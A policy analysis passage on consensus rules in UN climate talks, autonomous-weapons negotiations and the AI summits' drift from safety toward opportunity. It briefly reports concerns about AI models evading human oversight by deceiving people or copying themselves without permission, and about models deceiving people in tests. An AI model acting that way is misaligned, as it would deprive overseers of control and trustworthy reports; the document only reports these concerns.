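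*Unanimity or standing aside* (2023) argues that chairs could adopt a looser reading of consensus immediately, without changing any rules. This would help against one or two isolated objectors, but it carries risks. After Doha, Russia demanded a full review of decision-making, and the dispute paralysed the convention's body on implementation for a whole session in June 2013. The chair called a vote by show of hands on a point of order, as the draft rules allow. A great many delegations abstained, and Depledge thinks many of them did not know what to do.

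The climate convention also lets members amend the climate treaties by a three-quarters majority, so a small group cannot veto an amendment. Papua New Guinea, whose call for voting at Cancún is the subject of Scoop's *Mixed responses to PNG’s call for voting at Cancun*, joined Mexico in 2011 in proposing to use this procedure to add a voting rule to the convention. The proposal did not win enough support in two rounds of consultations. It is still on the provisional agenda each year, but members have not discussed it since 2018.

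This failure is evidence that a few oil exporters have not kept the consensus rule in place by themselves. They could not have blocked a three-quarters majority alone, so many other governments must have preferred consensus or thought the amendment not worth the trouble. The amendment would have bound only the countries that ratified it, so the conference might have ended up with some members subject to majority votes and others not. Most governments can also think of a subject on which they would expect to lose a vote. Depledge concludes that the practice has become deeply entrenched over time, which suggests that habit as well as a veto has helped sustain it.

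Members still adopted the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. Depledge reports a common view that the need for consensus has mainly slowed progress and weakened decisions. That is plausible, although a vote would not have obliged an outvoted country to ratify a protocol or cut its emissions.

### Who would have won a vote in Antalya?

The argument resumed in November 2026, when Tuvalu, supported by Monaco, suggested a working group to examine the options for voting. The Arab Group replied that consensus was the only way forward, according to a daily record of the talks quoted in *The COP we need* (Goodfellow, 2026). The group includes Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, which blocked the voting rule in 1995 and still oppose it for much the same reason. The missing rule therefore does badly on the third test, whether a choice has outlived its original causes.

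Ten days later the conference failed to adopt its main political text, the "Antalya pact". Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the European Union, the United Kingdom and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours. The text lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels. This time the countries that wanted stronger action used the veto. *The COP We Need #6* (Goodfellow, 2026) reports that one of them, Panama, had already said it would object to any decision that did not reform the rules, and that it asked for a simple majority to decide when consensus failed.

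Voting might not have helped the countries that objected. Goodfellow, who favours a voting rule, lists them as the EU, the United Kingdom, Norway, Panama, the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu and Belize. Counting each EU member separately, that makes 33 countries out of 198. Blocking a two-thirds majority would take 67 if everyone voted. Unless many silent countries agreed with the objectors, the rest could have adopted the weak text anyway.

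They might not have been able to pass a stronger text either. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, report that the EU claimed the support of 130 countries for a plan to move away from fossil fuels. Their own count, from unnamed sources, puts more than 100 developing countries against it. The two figures add up to more than the convention's membership, so at least one is wrong. Even 130 would have been two votes short of two thirds. But governments bargain differently when they know a vote may follow, so the positions they took under consensus are only a rough guide to how they would have voted.

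Climate Home News' *To reform climate COPs, we should start with the voting rules* suggests requiring either a seven-eighths majority or separate majorities of developed and developing countries. Under a seven-eighths rule, 25 countries could still block a decision. Separate majorities would protect donors and recipients from each other, but they would also write the old division between developed and developing countries into the voting rules just as it was losing its main use. The reforms that the UN climate secretariat announced on 3 December 2026 did not change the consensus rule, according to The Straits Times' *UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks* (2026).

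### Getting onto the agenda, and off it

The lack of a voting rule also affects what members may discuss. The secretariat drafts a provisional agenda with the president of the conference and sends it out at least six weeks ahead. It contains whatever the treaty or an earlier decision requires, any unfinished items and anything a member has proposed in time. Members adopt the agenda when the conference opens, and may add, delete, defer or amend items. One paragraph of rule 42 covers matters of procedure, so if the rule were in force, a simple majority could probably settle disputes over the agenda. Without it, a single determined member can keep a new item off the agenda.

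Costa Rica and Papua New Guinea got deforestation onto the agenda of the UN climate talks in 2005, but India's 2011 proposal to add intellectual property failed after long negotiations. Sometimes members hold a contested item "in abeyance", which keeps it on the provisional agenda without discussion. An item on the information in developing countries' national reports has been in abeyance since 2007. In Belém, the Brazilian presidency held consultations on eight proposed items. A president can also bring a subject into the final text without an agenda item, as happened with the ocean in 2019.

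Removing an item is hard for the same reason. Under draft rule 16, any unfinished item automatically goes onto the agenda of the next regular session unless members decide otherwise. In Antalya they applied this rule to three items, including decision-making. A government needs everyone's agreement to add a subject, but it can keep an old one on the agenda just by preventing members from concluding it. Like the safe range in the earlier veto example, this protects the subjects that were there first.

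The groups that drafted new climate treaties kept their agendas short and vague so that delegates would not fight over the wording. They also suspended their sessions instead of closing them, because a suspended session resumes with the same agenda, while a new session has to adopt one.

### Twenty-five years of climate agendas

*What's on the Agenda?* (Allan and Bhandary, 2024) collects the agendas of all the convention's negotiating bodies from 1995 to 2019. The 218 agendas contain 4,783 entries, drawn from 502 different sub-items, many of which appeared repeatedly. Nearly half of the entries (2,359) were procedural, such as the election of officers. Allan and Bhandary sorted the other 2,424 into fifteen categories. The table shows nine of these, with yearly averages from the year each category first appeared to 2019.

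| Category | First year | Entries | Entries per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency (national reporting) | 1995 | 538 | 21.5 |
| Mitigation (cutting emissions) | 1995 | 534 | 21.4 |
| Finance | 1995 | 266 | 10.6 |
| Response measures (side effects of climate policy) | 1997 | 224 | 9.7 |
| Adaptation | 1999 | 116 | 5.5 |
| Science and policy | 1995 | 70 | 2.8 |
| Compliance | 1995 | 65 | 2.6 |
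| Loss and damage | 2011 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Social issues | 2013 | 21 | 3.0 |

Seven categories were already present in 1995: the five dated 1995 in the table, plus technology and a mixed group of other subjects. They account for 1,735 of the 2,424 non-procedural entries, or 72 percent. This looks like strong evidence that the first agenda shaped all the later ones.

The figure overstates the persistence of early subjects because the older categories had more years to accumulate entries. Transparency had 25 years, while loss and damage, which concerns harm that countries cannot adapt to, had nine. Using each category's yearly average instead of its total lowers the share of the 1995 categories to about 66 percent. Loss and damage has appeared slightly more often per year than compliance or the link between science and policy, both present from the start. However, yearly averages are biased toward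 the newer categories, which existed only in later years, when agendas were longer.

The result also depends partly on how Allan and Bhandary classified some items. They counted the Adaptation Fund, which appears 41 times, under finance because delegates were discussing how to run and pay for it. Counting it under adaptation would have raised that category's total by a third and reduced the share of the 1995 categories from 72 to 70 percent.

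Even the corrected share is weak evidence that the Berlin agenda shaped later ones, because any climate treaty would probably have led governments to discuss emissions and how to report them. Categories this broad can also stay the same while their contents change. More than a third of the recurring mitigation items concern carbon markets, and Allan and Bhandary found that few seem to deal directly with cutting emissions from industry. The number of mitigation entries fell from 40 in 2012 to 18 in 2019, partly because the Paris Agreement left the content of pledges to each government.

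Response measures are better evidence of bargaining power. This category covers the harm that climate policies may do to other countries, particularly developing countries that depend on fossil fuels. It has almost twice as many entries as adaptation. Oil exporters cared a great deal about the subject and could delay an agenda that left it out.

Emissions from international aviation and shipping are the most frequent mitigation item, with 38 entries. Allan and Bhandary found no substantive discussion of the item since 2005, the date of the last substantive document on the convention's website. The Kyoto Protocol had directed developed countries to work on these emissions through the UN agencies for aviation and shipping, so most of the bargaining took place elsewhere. The item stayed on the agenda because members neither finished it nor agreed to drop it.

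An item can leave the agenda when members reach a decision. A pilot scheme for joint emission projects had 29 entries, but members stopped considering it in 2001. A subject may therefore stay on the agenda for a long time because governments care about it, because they review it regularly or because they cannot agree. Allan and Bhandary warn that they cannot tell these cases apart using their database.

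### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

Governments have also discussed autonomous weapons under a consensus rule. In a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, called for a moratorium on weapons that could choose and attack targets without further human intervention. The Council could have taken up the subject, but that November the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons accepted their French chair's proposal to discuss it, and they held a first meeting in Geneva in May 2014.

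States had good reasons to choose this convention. It dates from 1980 and restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its members can add protocols on new weapons, and in 1995 they banned blinding lasers before any army had used them in war. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belonged to it. Because members decide by consensus, these countries could join the discussion without the risk that a majority would impose a new protocol on them.

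The consensus rule slowed the talks. Members held only fourteen days of informal meetings in the first three years, and a formal group of experts did not meet until November 2017. The next year Russia opposed a plan for ten days of meetings in 2019, and the others settled for seven. In 2019 members adopted eleven nonbinding guiding principles. Many governments wanted to begin negotiating a treaty in 2021, but others, including Russia, India and the United States, were opposed, and the members only continued the discussions. In March 2022 Russia held up the agenda, so the experts had to meet informally.

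On 21 November 2026, after more than twelve years of meetings, governments agreed to start developing international rules, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Many of them had wanted to begin this work in 2021. Experts have two years to draw up a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement.

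The venue also shaped what delegates discussed. The convention belongs to the law of armed conflict, so they mostly asked whether a weapon could tell soldiers from civilians, whether an attack would be proportionate and how much control a human commander needed. The members' mandate referred to "lethal" autonomous weapons. Delegates paid much less attention to how police and border forces might use similar machines in peacetime, which would have been a central question at the Human Rights Council. Heyns had started from the right to life and human dignity. Campaigners and some governments kept raising both in Geneva, but they had to connect them to a treaty about the conduct of war.

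Frustrated governments turned to the UN General Assembly, where every UN member can take part and a majority can decide. Austria led a resolution in December 2023 that asked the Secretary-General to gather states' views. It passed by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. A second resolution a year later passed by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, and led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025. These covered human rights, ethics and the spread of the weapons as well as the law of war. The United States and Russia voted against a further resolution in late 2025.

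The 166 votes were 90 percent of those cast, counting abstentions, so the resolution would have passed even under a seven-eighths rule. But the supporters were voting for consultations, which required very little of them. They also chose to encourage the Geneva talks rather than open their own treaty negotiations. A treaty without the main military powers would mostly bind states unlikely to build such weapons, and supporters disagreed about whether it would be worth having.

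The 2013 choice of venue therefore explains the legal framing better than the outcome. Another venue was available, and delegates' arguments followed the convention's subject quite closely. The slow pace came from the consensus rule and the interests of states that would have resisted binding rules anywhere. In the General Assembly, those states would have had to vote against a text and stay outside it, but in Geneva they could block it for everyone.

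### Summits without a standing agenda

The AI summits have no rules of procedure, not even draft ones. Each host writes its own agenda, and every host since Bletchley has used this freedom to change the emphasis. The summits also have no counterpart to draft rule 16, so a subject that governments leave unfinished at one summit appears at the next only if the new host wants it there. With such a rule, the risks of advanced AI would have stayed on the agenda after Bletchley until everyone agreed to remove them, though governments might have made no more progress on them than on shipping emissions.

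The loose format has an advantage over consensus because a government that refuses to sign a voluntary text can't stop others from signing, though it also loses little by refusing. When the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement in 2025, some 60 others signed it anyway. Under the rules of the climate talks, those two objections could have left the summit with no statement.

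Several proposals would make the summits more regular. Velasco argues in *The AI Summit Series*, written before the Paris summit, that the widening range of subjects had begun to make the meetings less distinctive. Heads of government and company chiefs already have the G7, the G20, the World Economic Forum and many other meetings to attend, and they will skip a summit that offers nothing different. Velasco recommends a three-to-five-year plan, which hosts would update but seldom change substantially, and working groups that continue from one summit to the next. The summits would still focus mainly on advanced AI and be closely connected to the work of the AI safety institutes.

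Velasco and colleagues proposed a more detailed version of this in 2025. A small core staff would stay on from summit to summit and work with a team from the host country. They prefer this to a fully independent secretariat, which would cost more and require long negotiations. The choice of parent organisation could also cause distrust, since China, for example, does not belong to the OECD. Summits would be held annually, with meetings of officials and ministers in between to check on earlier commitments. Countries would bid to host two years in advance, and the role would rotate between regions.

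The proposal would keep safety on the agenda by letting the host set only part of it. A committee of leading AI countries would set the programme for a core track on advanced AI, and the host would decide what to discuss in a second, broader track. The previous, current and next hosts would work from a shared plan, similar to the 18-month programmes that three successive presidencies of the Council of the European Union draw up together.

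The committee would need a way to settle disagreements, and the summits would then face the problem that made the Berlin conference fail. If every member had to agree, the United States or China could keep any subject off the core track. If a majority could decide, either country might leave, and a track on advanced AI would be much less useful without both of them. The host would still make the final decision on what its summit produced, so it could keep the safety track but let that track achieve nothing.

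Velasco and colleagues acknowledge the case for flexibility. Flexibility gave the early hosts a reason to make an effort, and a government that has to follow someone else's programme may send a junior minister or not bid to host at all. Formal rules could also make it harder to respond when the technology changes. Velasco and colleagues think participating governments' commitment matters more than any particular design. Most secretariats are created through a treaty and then organise conferences, whereas the AI summits began without a treaty or secretariat. This let them start quickly, but agreeing on a structure may be harder now that far more governments take part.

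The climate talks suggest that formal structure provides less continuity than its supporters hope. The talks have had a permanent secretariat, yearly conferences and a standing agenda since the 1990s. Yet in December 2026 the secretariat announced reforms that included "greater strategic continuity" between conferences and a stronger role in advising the countries that preside over them. A standing agenda can keep a subject in the programme, but a new president still decides where to direct political effort.

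Some of the proposed coordination would require no new rules. Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, the next two hosts, could agree with India, the previous host, on a few subjects that all three meetings would cover. If these three countries cannot agree, a committee of sixteen members is unlikely to.

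## How the AI summits moved from safety to opportunity

The word "risk" appears 18 times in the declaration that 28 countries and the European Union signed at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and not at all in the one that 90 countries endorsed in New Delhi in February 2026. The summits have no standing agenda, so each host could choose its own priorities. This allowed the subject to change, but it does not explain why later hosts kept moving it from safety toward opportunity.

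### What governments signed

The first four summits produced five main texts, because leaders and ministers issued separate texts in Seoul. The table compares all five, using the copies that the Australian Government published for Seoul, the Prime Minister of Canada for Paris and India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) for New Delhi.

| Text | Stated purpose | Risks named | Main commitments | Signatories |
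|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Safe development of AI, and its use for the good of all | Misuse, loss of control, cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation | Joint research on frontier risks; national policies based on risk | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul leaders, 2024 | Cooperation on safety, innovation and inclusivity | A "broad range", not specified | Support for AI safety institutes and links between them | 10 countries and the EU |
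| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Practical steps towards the same three goals | Chemical and biological weapons; AI that evades human oversight | Work on thresholds for severe risk | 27 countries and the EU |
| Paris, 2025 | The public interest and narrower digital divides | Threats to information integrity; market concentration | A public-interest AI platform; observatories on energy and jobs | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
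| New Delhi, 2026 | Sharing the benefits of AI with all humanity | None, apart from "potential security aspects" | Voluntary charters, platforms and guides | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* opens with the opportunities of AI, but the work it plans is about frontier models. The governments said the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or because people could not control them. They promised to study these risks together and to write their own policies, which could differ between countries, but the declaration did not oblige any of them to regulate. New Zealand joined in October 2024, according to the declaration's updated page.

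The Seoul summit covered more subjects, but the ministers there were more specific about the dangers. They described models that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They planned to work out when such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit in France. Safety therefore stayed on the agenda alongside innovation and inclusivity, at least at first.

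The Paris summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Élysée, 2025) does not mention those thresholds. France had no obligation to take up the ministers' unfinished work, and the statement lists six other priorities, including access to AI, jobs, sustainability and innovation without market concentration. According to the statement, nine countries, including France, India, Kenya and Germany, founded a platform for public-interest AI.

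The signatories in Paris praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits as essential to cooperation on safety but only "noted" the voluntary commitments made there. An article from eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, describes this wording as just short of ignoring the commitments. The signatories also promised to address risks to information integrity and to continue work on transparency.

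The New Delhi summit's organisers divided the subject into seven "chakras", or pillars, such as human capital, science and access for social empowerment. Governments "take note" of a voluntary document or platform six times in the declaration. In one short part, on secure and trusted AI, they recognise the importance of security, voluntary measures by industry and a shared collection of technical tools. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who campaigns for AI safety, called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" in Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). He wanted governments to turn them into binding law.

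Most of the 28 countries at Bletchley also signed in Paris and New Delhi. The Paris list includes 22 of them, all but the United States, Britain, Israel, Saudi Arabia, the Philippines and Turkey. The New Delhi list includes 26, all but Nigeria and Turkey. Governments that had signed a declaration about catastrophic harm were therefore willing to sign one that left it out.

### Counting the words

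A word count gives a rough check on how much the texts changed. The figures below cover the body of each text, without titles, headings, footnotes or closing lists of signatories. A hyphenated word counts as one word. The count for each term includes plurals and compounds, such as "risks" and "risk-based" for "risk", and uses in the names of organisations and events. It excludes related words such as "safe", "innovative", "developing" and "developmental". Each cell gives the rate per 1,000 words, with the number of uses in brackets.

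| Text | Length in words | Safety | Risk | Innovation | Development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 1,135 | 10.6 (12) | 15.9 (18) | 1.8 (2) | 4.4 (5) |
| Seoul leaders | 682 | 11.7 (8) | 5.9 (4) | 4.4 (3) | 10.3 (7) |
| Seoul ministers | 1,771 | 11.3 (20) | 12.4 (22) | 4.0 (7) | 10.2 (18) |
| Paris | 796 | 5.0 (4) | 1.3 (1) | 3.8 (3) | 10.1 (8) |
| New Delhi | 891 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 3.4 (3) | 12.3 (11) |

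The New Delhi declaration does not use the words "risk" or "safety", as the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA noticed. It does not use "safe" either. Governments wrote of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI in Seoul and Paris, but of "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI in New Delhi.

The count gives less support to the idea that innovation replaced safety. The Paris statement uses "safety" four times and "innovation" three, although eTrade for all describes Paris as the point where the language moved to innovation, governance and the public good. "Innovation" was slightly more frequent in the Seoul texts. These numbers are too small for the differences to mean much, since one more use of "innovation" in the Paris statement would have raised its rate from 3.8 to 5.0. But they suggest that the later texts lost language about danger without gaining much about innovation. At Paris, enthusiasm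 for innovation appeared mainly in the speeches and investment announcements.

Counting uses of the word "development" is misleading because it has two meanings. At Bletchley, four of the five uses were about the economic development of countries, as in "the development gap". In Seoul, most were about building AI systems. In New Delhi, only one of the eleven, "economic and social development", clearly had the economic meaning, and most of the others were about skills, research or AI systems. India's interest in poorer countries is clearer in the New Delhi text's passages on affordable computing and access.

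### The agenda widens, 2023–2025

The hosts of the next two summits were already known when the first one opened. On 1 November 2023, SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023) reported that South Korea would host the next summit within six months and France would host another about a year later.

South Korea and Britain widened the agenda before they co-hosted the Seoul summit. Their programme still put safety first but added talks on inclusion and innovation, according to the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park*. Britain therefore helped to broaden its own agenda within six months of the Bletchley Park summit. The Seoul leaders also looked forward to an "AI Action Summit" in France, so the French had chosen their new title by May 2024.

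France went much further than South Korea. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the organisers had cut almost all discussion of risk. A speaker in the opening address dismissed existential risk (the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future) as science fiction. Companies and researchers had to present their safety frameworks and findings on security threats in hotels around the city. The discussion of the new International AI Safety Report, which governments had backed at Bletchley, took place in a back room. Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that speakers said fairly little about harms AI was already causing.

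The text was largely settled before the delegates arrived. The Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that EU governments finished voting to endorse it on 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened. A draft also leaked, and by the first morning participants were complaining that it was vague.

### Two refusals in Paris

On the second day of the Paris summit, US vice president JD Vance said he was not there to talk about AI safety. He criticised burdensome regulation and argued that when a large established company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether those rules would benefit the public or the company. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's statement.

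The United States' reasons for not signing the statement are only partly known. The Oman Observer reports that the United States warned regulation could slow innovation. RUSI mentions widespread speculation about the statement's language on diversity and inclusion, while eTrade for all suspects that the new administration found the emphasis on the public good and the United Nations too left-wing.

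RUSI also cites a report in The Times that the United States had insisted on a statement with no reference to existential risk, AI's environmental effects or the United Nations. If the report was right, France accepted only the first condition, since the published text does not mention existential risk but refers to the other two subjects several times. That condition may have been easy to accept, because even the Bletchley declaration had not used the word "existential".

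The British government gave a different explanation, complaining that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. eTrade for all links this to Britain's interest in leading on AI safety, and notes that the prime minister did not attend the Paris summit.

Britain, at least officially, wanted the statement to include more on security, so the two governments did not both reject it for being too cautious. But a year later Britain signed the New Delhi declaration, which contains nothing on national security and no plan for global governance. Either its stated reasons in Paris were incomplete or it had since lowered its expectations.

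### New Delhi and the largest possible list

Abhishek Singh, one of the lead organisers of the New Delhi summit, described three goals in Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much*. Countries would discuss using AI to empower people and promote innovation, India would present itself as "the service provider for AI for the whole world", and poorer countries would get better access to computing power, data and algorithms. Singh insisted that the safety of frontier models was still under discussion, and one of the seven working groups, led by Brazil and Japan, dealt with safe and trusted AI. But he thought "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park" and that over two years "the worst has not come true".

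The working group was supposed to produce shared tools and a global governance framework, but only the tools appear in the declaration.

The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) includes a draft dated 10 February 2026 that already lacks the words "risk" and "safety". The final version differs only in minor spelling and grammar corrections, so delegates did not remove the words during the summit. The draft is marked as revised, though, so earlier objections from the United States or another government could have influenced it.

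In the last days, India tried to get more governments to sign. The organisers delayed the declaration by a day, and the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said they were "just trying to maximize the number", according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*. More than 70 had agreed by then, and Vaishnaw hoped for more than 80. The final signatories include Russia and Ukraine, Israel and Iran, and the United States, China and Cuba.

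A text acceptable to all of them could not contain much that anyone disliked. Besides risk and safety, the declaration also leaves out human rights, gender equality, privacy and the United Nations. The Paris statement had mentioned all of these except privacy. This suggests that India was not singling out safety, and may have dropped anything that could have led a signatory to refuse.

The United States signed even though its delegation head, Michael Kratsios, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI". It also signed a separate declaration with India that promised an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) suggests that the United States may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal international bodies. That fits both decisions to sign, but it does not explain why the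 United States refused to sign the Paris statement, which was also voluntary.

### Was Bletchley the exception?

The move from safety to opportunity looks less surprising given the international work on AI before 2023. The UN's telecommunications agency had held AI for Good summits since 2017. In May 2019, the members of the OECD and several other countries adopted five principles for AI. The first was inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. The others covered human-centred values and fairness, transparency, accountability, and "robustness, security and safety". A month later, the G20, which includes China, India and Russia, endorsed principles based on these.

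The Global Partnership on AI followed in June 2020. Canada and France led its creation, and its first working groups covered responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. South Korea, France and India, the three summit hosts after Britain, were all founding members. In 2021 the members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics. The G7 published principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI two days before the Bletchley summit.

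On this view, the British had departed from a familiar combination of trust and growth, and the later hosts were returning to it. RUSI largely accepts this history but interprets it differently. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that Bletchley was useful because other organisations were already discussing the wider benefits and harms of AI, while governments had nowhere to discuss the most advanced systems. Both sides can therefore call Bletchley an exception, but they disagree about whether its focus on those systems was worth keeping.

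This history explains the Paris summit better than the New Delhi summit. The Paris priorities would have fitted well into the Global Partnership's programme. But the OECD principles of 2019 include safety and call for developers to manage risk systematically throughout a system's life. The New Delhi declaration therefore put less emphasis on safety than the earlier consensus did.

### Four explanations

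The hosts' interests fit the order of events well. Each text contains something its host wanted. The Seoul ministers encouraged low-power AI chips, which obviously interest a country with a large semiconductor industry. The Paris statement praises "energy-friendly" AI, which eTrade for all connects with France's nuclear power. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, has attended all four summits. He thinks French leaders wanted to show that Europe could do more with AI than regulate it, as he explains in the podcast *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (Singh and Cuéllar, 2026). Britain's emphasis on safety was also a host's choice, made by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, who left office in July 2024.

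The hosts' interests do not explain why Britain itself helped to widen the agenda in Seoul, or why no later host wanted to make safety its speciality, as Britain had.

The change of government in the United States came too late to have started the shift. Donald Trump took office in January 2025, eight months after the leaders in Seoul had paired safety with innovation and referred to the French "Action" summit. His administration could have affected the final wording in Paris and the preparations for New Delhi. It refused to sign a text that mentioned safety and later signed one that did not, but the second text also left out gender equality and the United Nations, so it is unclear from these decisions which omission mattered.

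Economic competition was already strong in 2023. The Bletchley declaration refers to "the acceleration of investment in technology", so competition alone cannot explain why governments agreed on safety then but much less so later. But the sums involved grew considerably. In Paris, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced €200 billion for AI, on top of France's €109 billion. CEPA compares these sums with the American Stargate project, which aims to spend $500 billion. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, put the boost from the Indian summit at $200 billion. A government hoping to attract such sums has a reason to keep warnings about catastrophe out of its programme.

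Wider membership probably best explains why the New Delhi text contains so little. India's Press Information Bureau (2026) counted more than 100 countries in the seven working groups, and most of them worry more about getting access to AI than about losing control of it. In a speech published by the United Nations, the Secretary-General warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". However, wider membership cannot explain the first change, since leaders from only ten countries and the EU agreed to the broader formula in Seoul. Poorer countries had also already got their concerns into the Bletchley text, which refers to developing countries, the digital divide and capacity building.

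The US election, the investment boom, poorer countries' demand for access and the later hosts' economic interests did not depend on Britain's agenda in 2023. If Sunak had held an "AI Opportunity Summit" instead, the texts from Paris and New Delhi might have looked much the same. The Seoul ministers probably would not have discussed severe risks, because that discussion built directly on Bletchley. The choice of subject therefore seems to have affected the wording strongly for about six months and weakly after that.

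The choice of format probably mattered more, because nothing governments agreed at Bletchley prevented later hosts from shifting the focus away from safety to suit their own interests. Outside pressures may still have been decisive, since a fixed agenda could have kept safety on the programme without any progress, as has happened with shipping emissions at the climate talks.

### A loss or a correction?

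People who regret the change mainly argue that the summits gave up something no other meeting provided. Only the United States and China can build frontier models, according to Transformer, and most other governments have little influence over how companies build them. Lucia Velasco, the researcher who proposed separate core and public-interest tracks, asks why an AI superpower would discuss national security with a country that develops almost no AI. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the group AI Safety Connect, worried that seven themes would dilute what Bletchley had started. A smaller meeting could also produce more concrete results, such as the safety commitments companies made in Seoul.

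They also think the timing was bad. Ó hÉigeartaigh pointed out in 2025 that the heads of leading AI companies expected systems to match or exceed people at most mental work within a few years. Two of those companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, acknowledged shortly before the New Delhi summit that their newest models might pose serious dangers, as Transformer noted. Singh's observation that the worst had not happened in two years is a weak answer, because the concern was about models more capable than those of 2023.

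Ó hÉigeartaigh does not want the summits to return to their first agenda, because he thinks a meeting that tried to cover extreme risk, economic growth and social harms together would do all of them badly. He prefers a separate process for a few countries with the necessary expertise, and expects the United States to accept narrow cooperation on security more readily than broad regulation.

Supporters of the change argue that Bletchley focused on speculative dangers while AI was already affecting jobs, consumers and public services. eTrade for all calls Paris "a triumph of clarity and purpose" and praises the summit's attention to market concentration, workers and the public interest. eTrade for all also takes seriously Vance's suspicion that large companies favour safety rules because they hold back smaller competitors. A summit that discusses only the most advanced models can leave out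 most of what people want governments to do about AI.

Cuéllar is more moderate, calling the French change of direction "predictable and reasonable" and comparing AI with other technologies that have lengthened lives when institutions spread their benefits. In New Delhi he heard people talk about crop yields, public services and their families' jobs. He thinks a programme that most countries have no part in will struggle to win their support, so he does not see these concerns as diluting the safety agenda. Rachel Adams, founder of the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, told Transformer that discussions of AI safety had not included enough expertise from the global South. Adams and several partners launched a research network on the subject at the summit.

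Cuéllar also thinks governments still take loss of control too lightly, and mentions models that deceive people in controlled tests. He and Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore agree about much of the danger, and disagree mainly about whether a large public summit is the place to deal with it. The case for a correction is stronger if Paris and New Delhi added to the work on safety than if they replaced it, and the summit texts contain hardly any plans to continue that work. One expert told Transformer that the series was worth keeping anyway, because governments would be grateful for an existing forum if something went badly wrong.

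### The programme for Geneva

The next summit is due at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications lists two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity for everyone, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". This combination is closer to Seoul's than to New Delhi's. The word "safe" is back, but it describes how people use AI, not specifically how companies build frontier models. The Swiss have left the plan open to respond to new developments and will hold "Road to Geneva" consultations in the months before the summit.

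The Swiss government appointed the physicist Fabiola Gianotti, former head of CERN, to lead preparations for the 2027 Geneva summit. It expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs and promises that sponsors will have no influence on the agenda (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026).

Albert Rösti, the responsible minister, began by calling in July 2026 for international regulation that was as lean as possible (*Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung*, 2026). He also wanted the summit to address developing countries' participation, according to La Télé, and to connect rules more closely with science and practical uses.

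Members from every group in the Swiss parliament have since pushed to put global AI risks at the centre of the summit, Schurter (2026) reported on 2 October in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*. The government partly shared the concern but opposed a first motion for international rules on severe AI risks, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

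The government has been friendlier to a second, cross-party initiative for a more ambitious summit and the money to support it. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament who backs the initiative, reports that the government hesitated at first but now recommends accepting it. In his column *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* (Andrey, 2026), he asks for an international agreement on extreme risks, like those for nuclear energy and large banks, and for independent testing of models that companies now mostly test themselves. He also wants to change the summit's motto to "Innovation through Trust", because he thinks hospitals, power grids and public offices will adopt only AI they can rely on.

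## Which bodies created at the start outlasted the agenda

A summit host can simply leave a subject out of the next declaration, but closing an organisation takes more effort because someone has to cancel its budget, move its staff and disappoint the people who rely on its work. An organisation that publishes on a schedule also brings its subject to governments' attention every year or two, even if they haven't asked. The first two AI summits produced a scientific report, a group of government testing institutes and a set of promises by companies. All three still existed in late 2026, though some were in much better condition than others.

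### The climate panel of 1988

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, more than two years before the treaty talks began. An earlier advisory group was made up of a few scientists who did not represent governments. The United States in particular wanted governments to have more control, so governments became the IPCC's members and scientists wrote its reports. The founders asked the panel to assess the science of climate change, its effects and the possible responses, and its three working groups still roughly follow this division.

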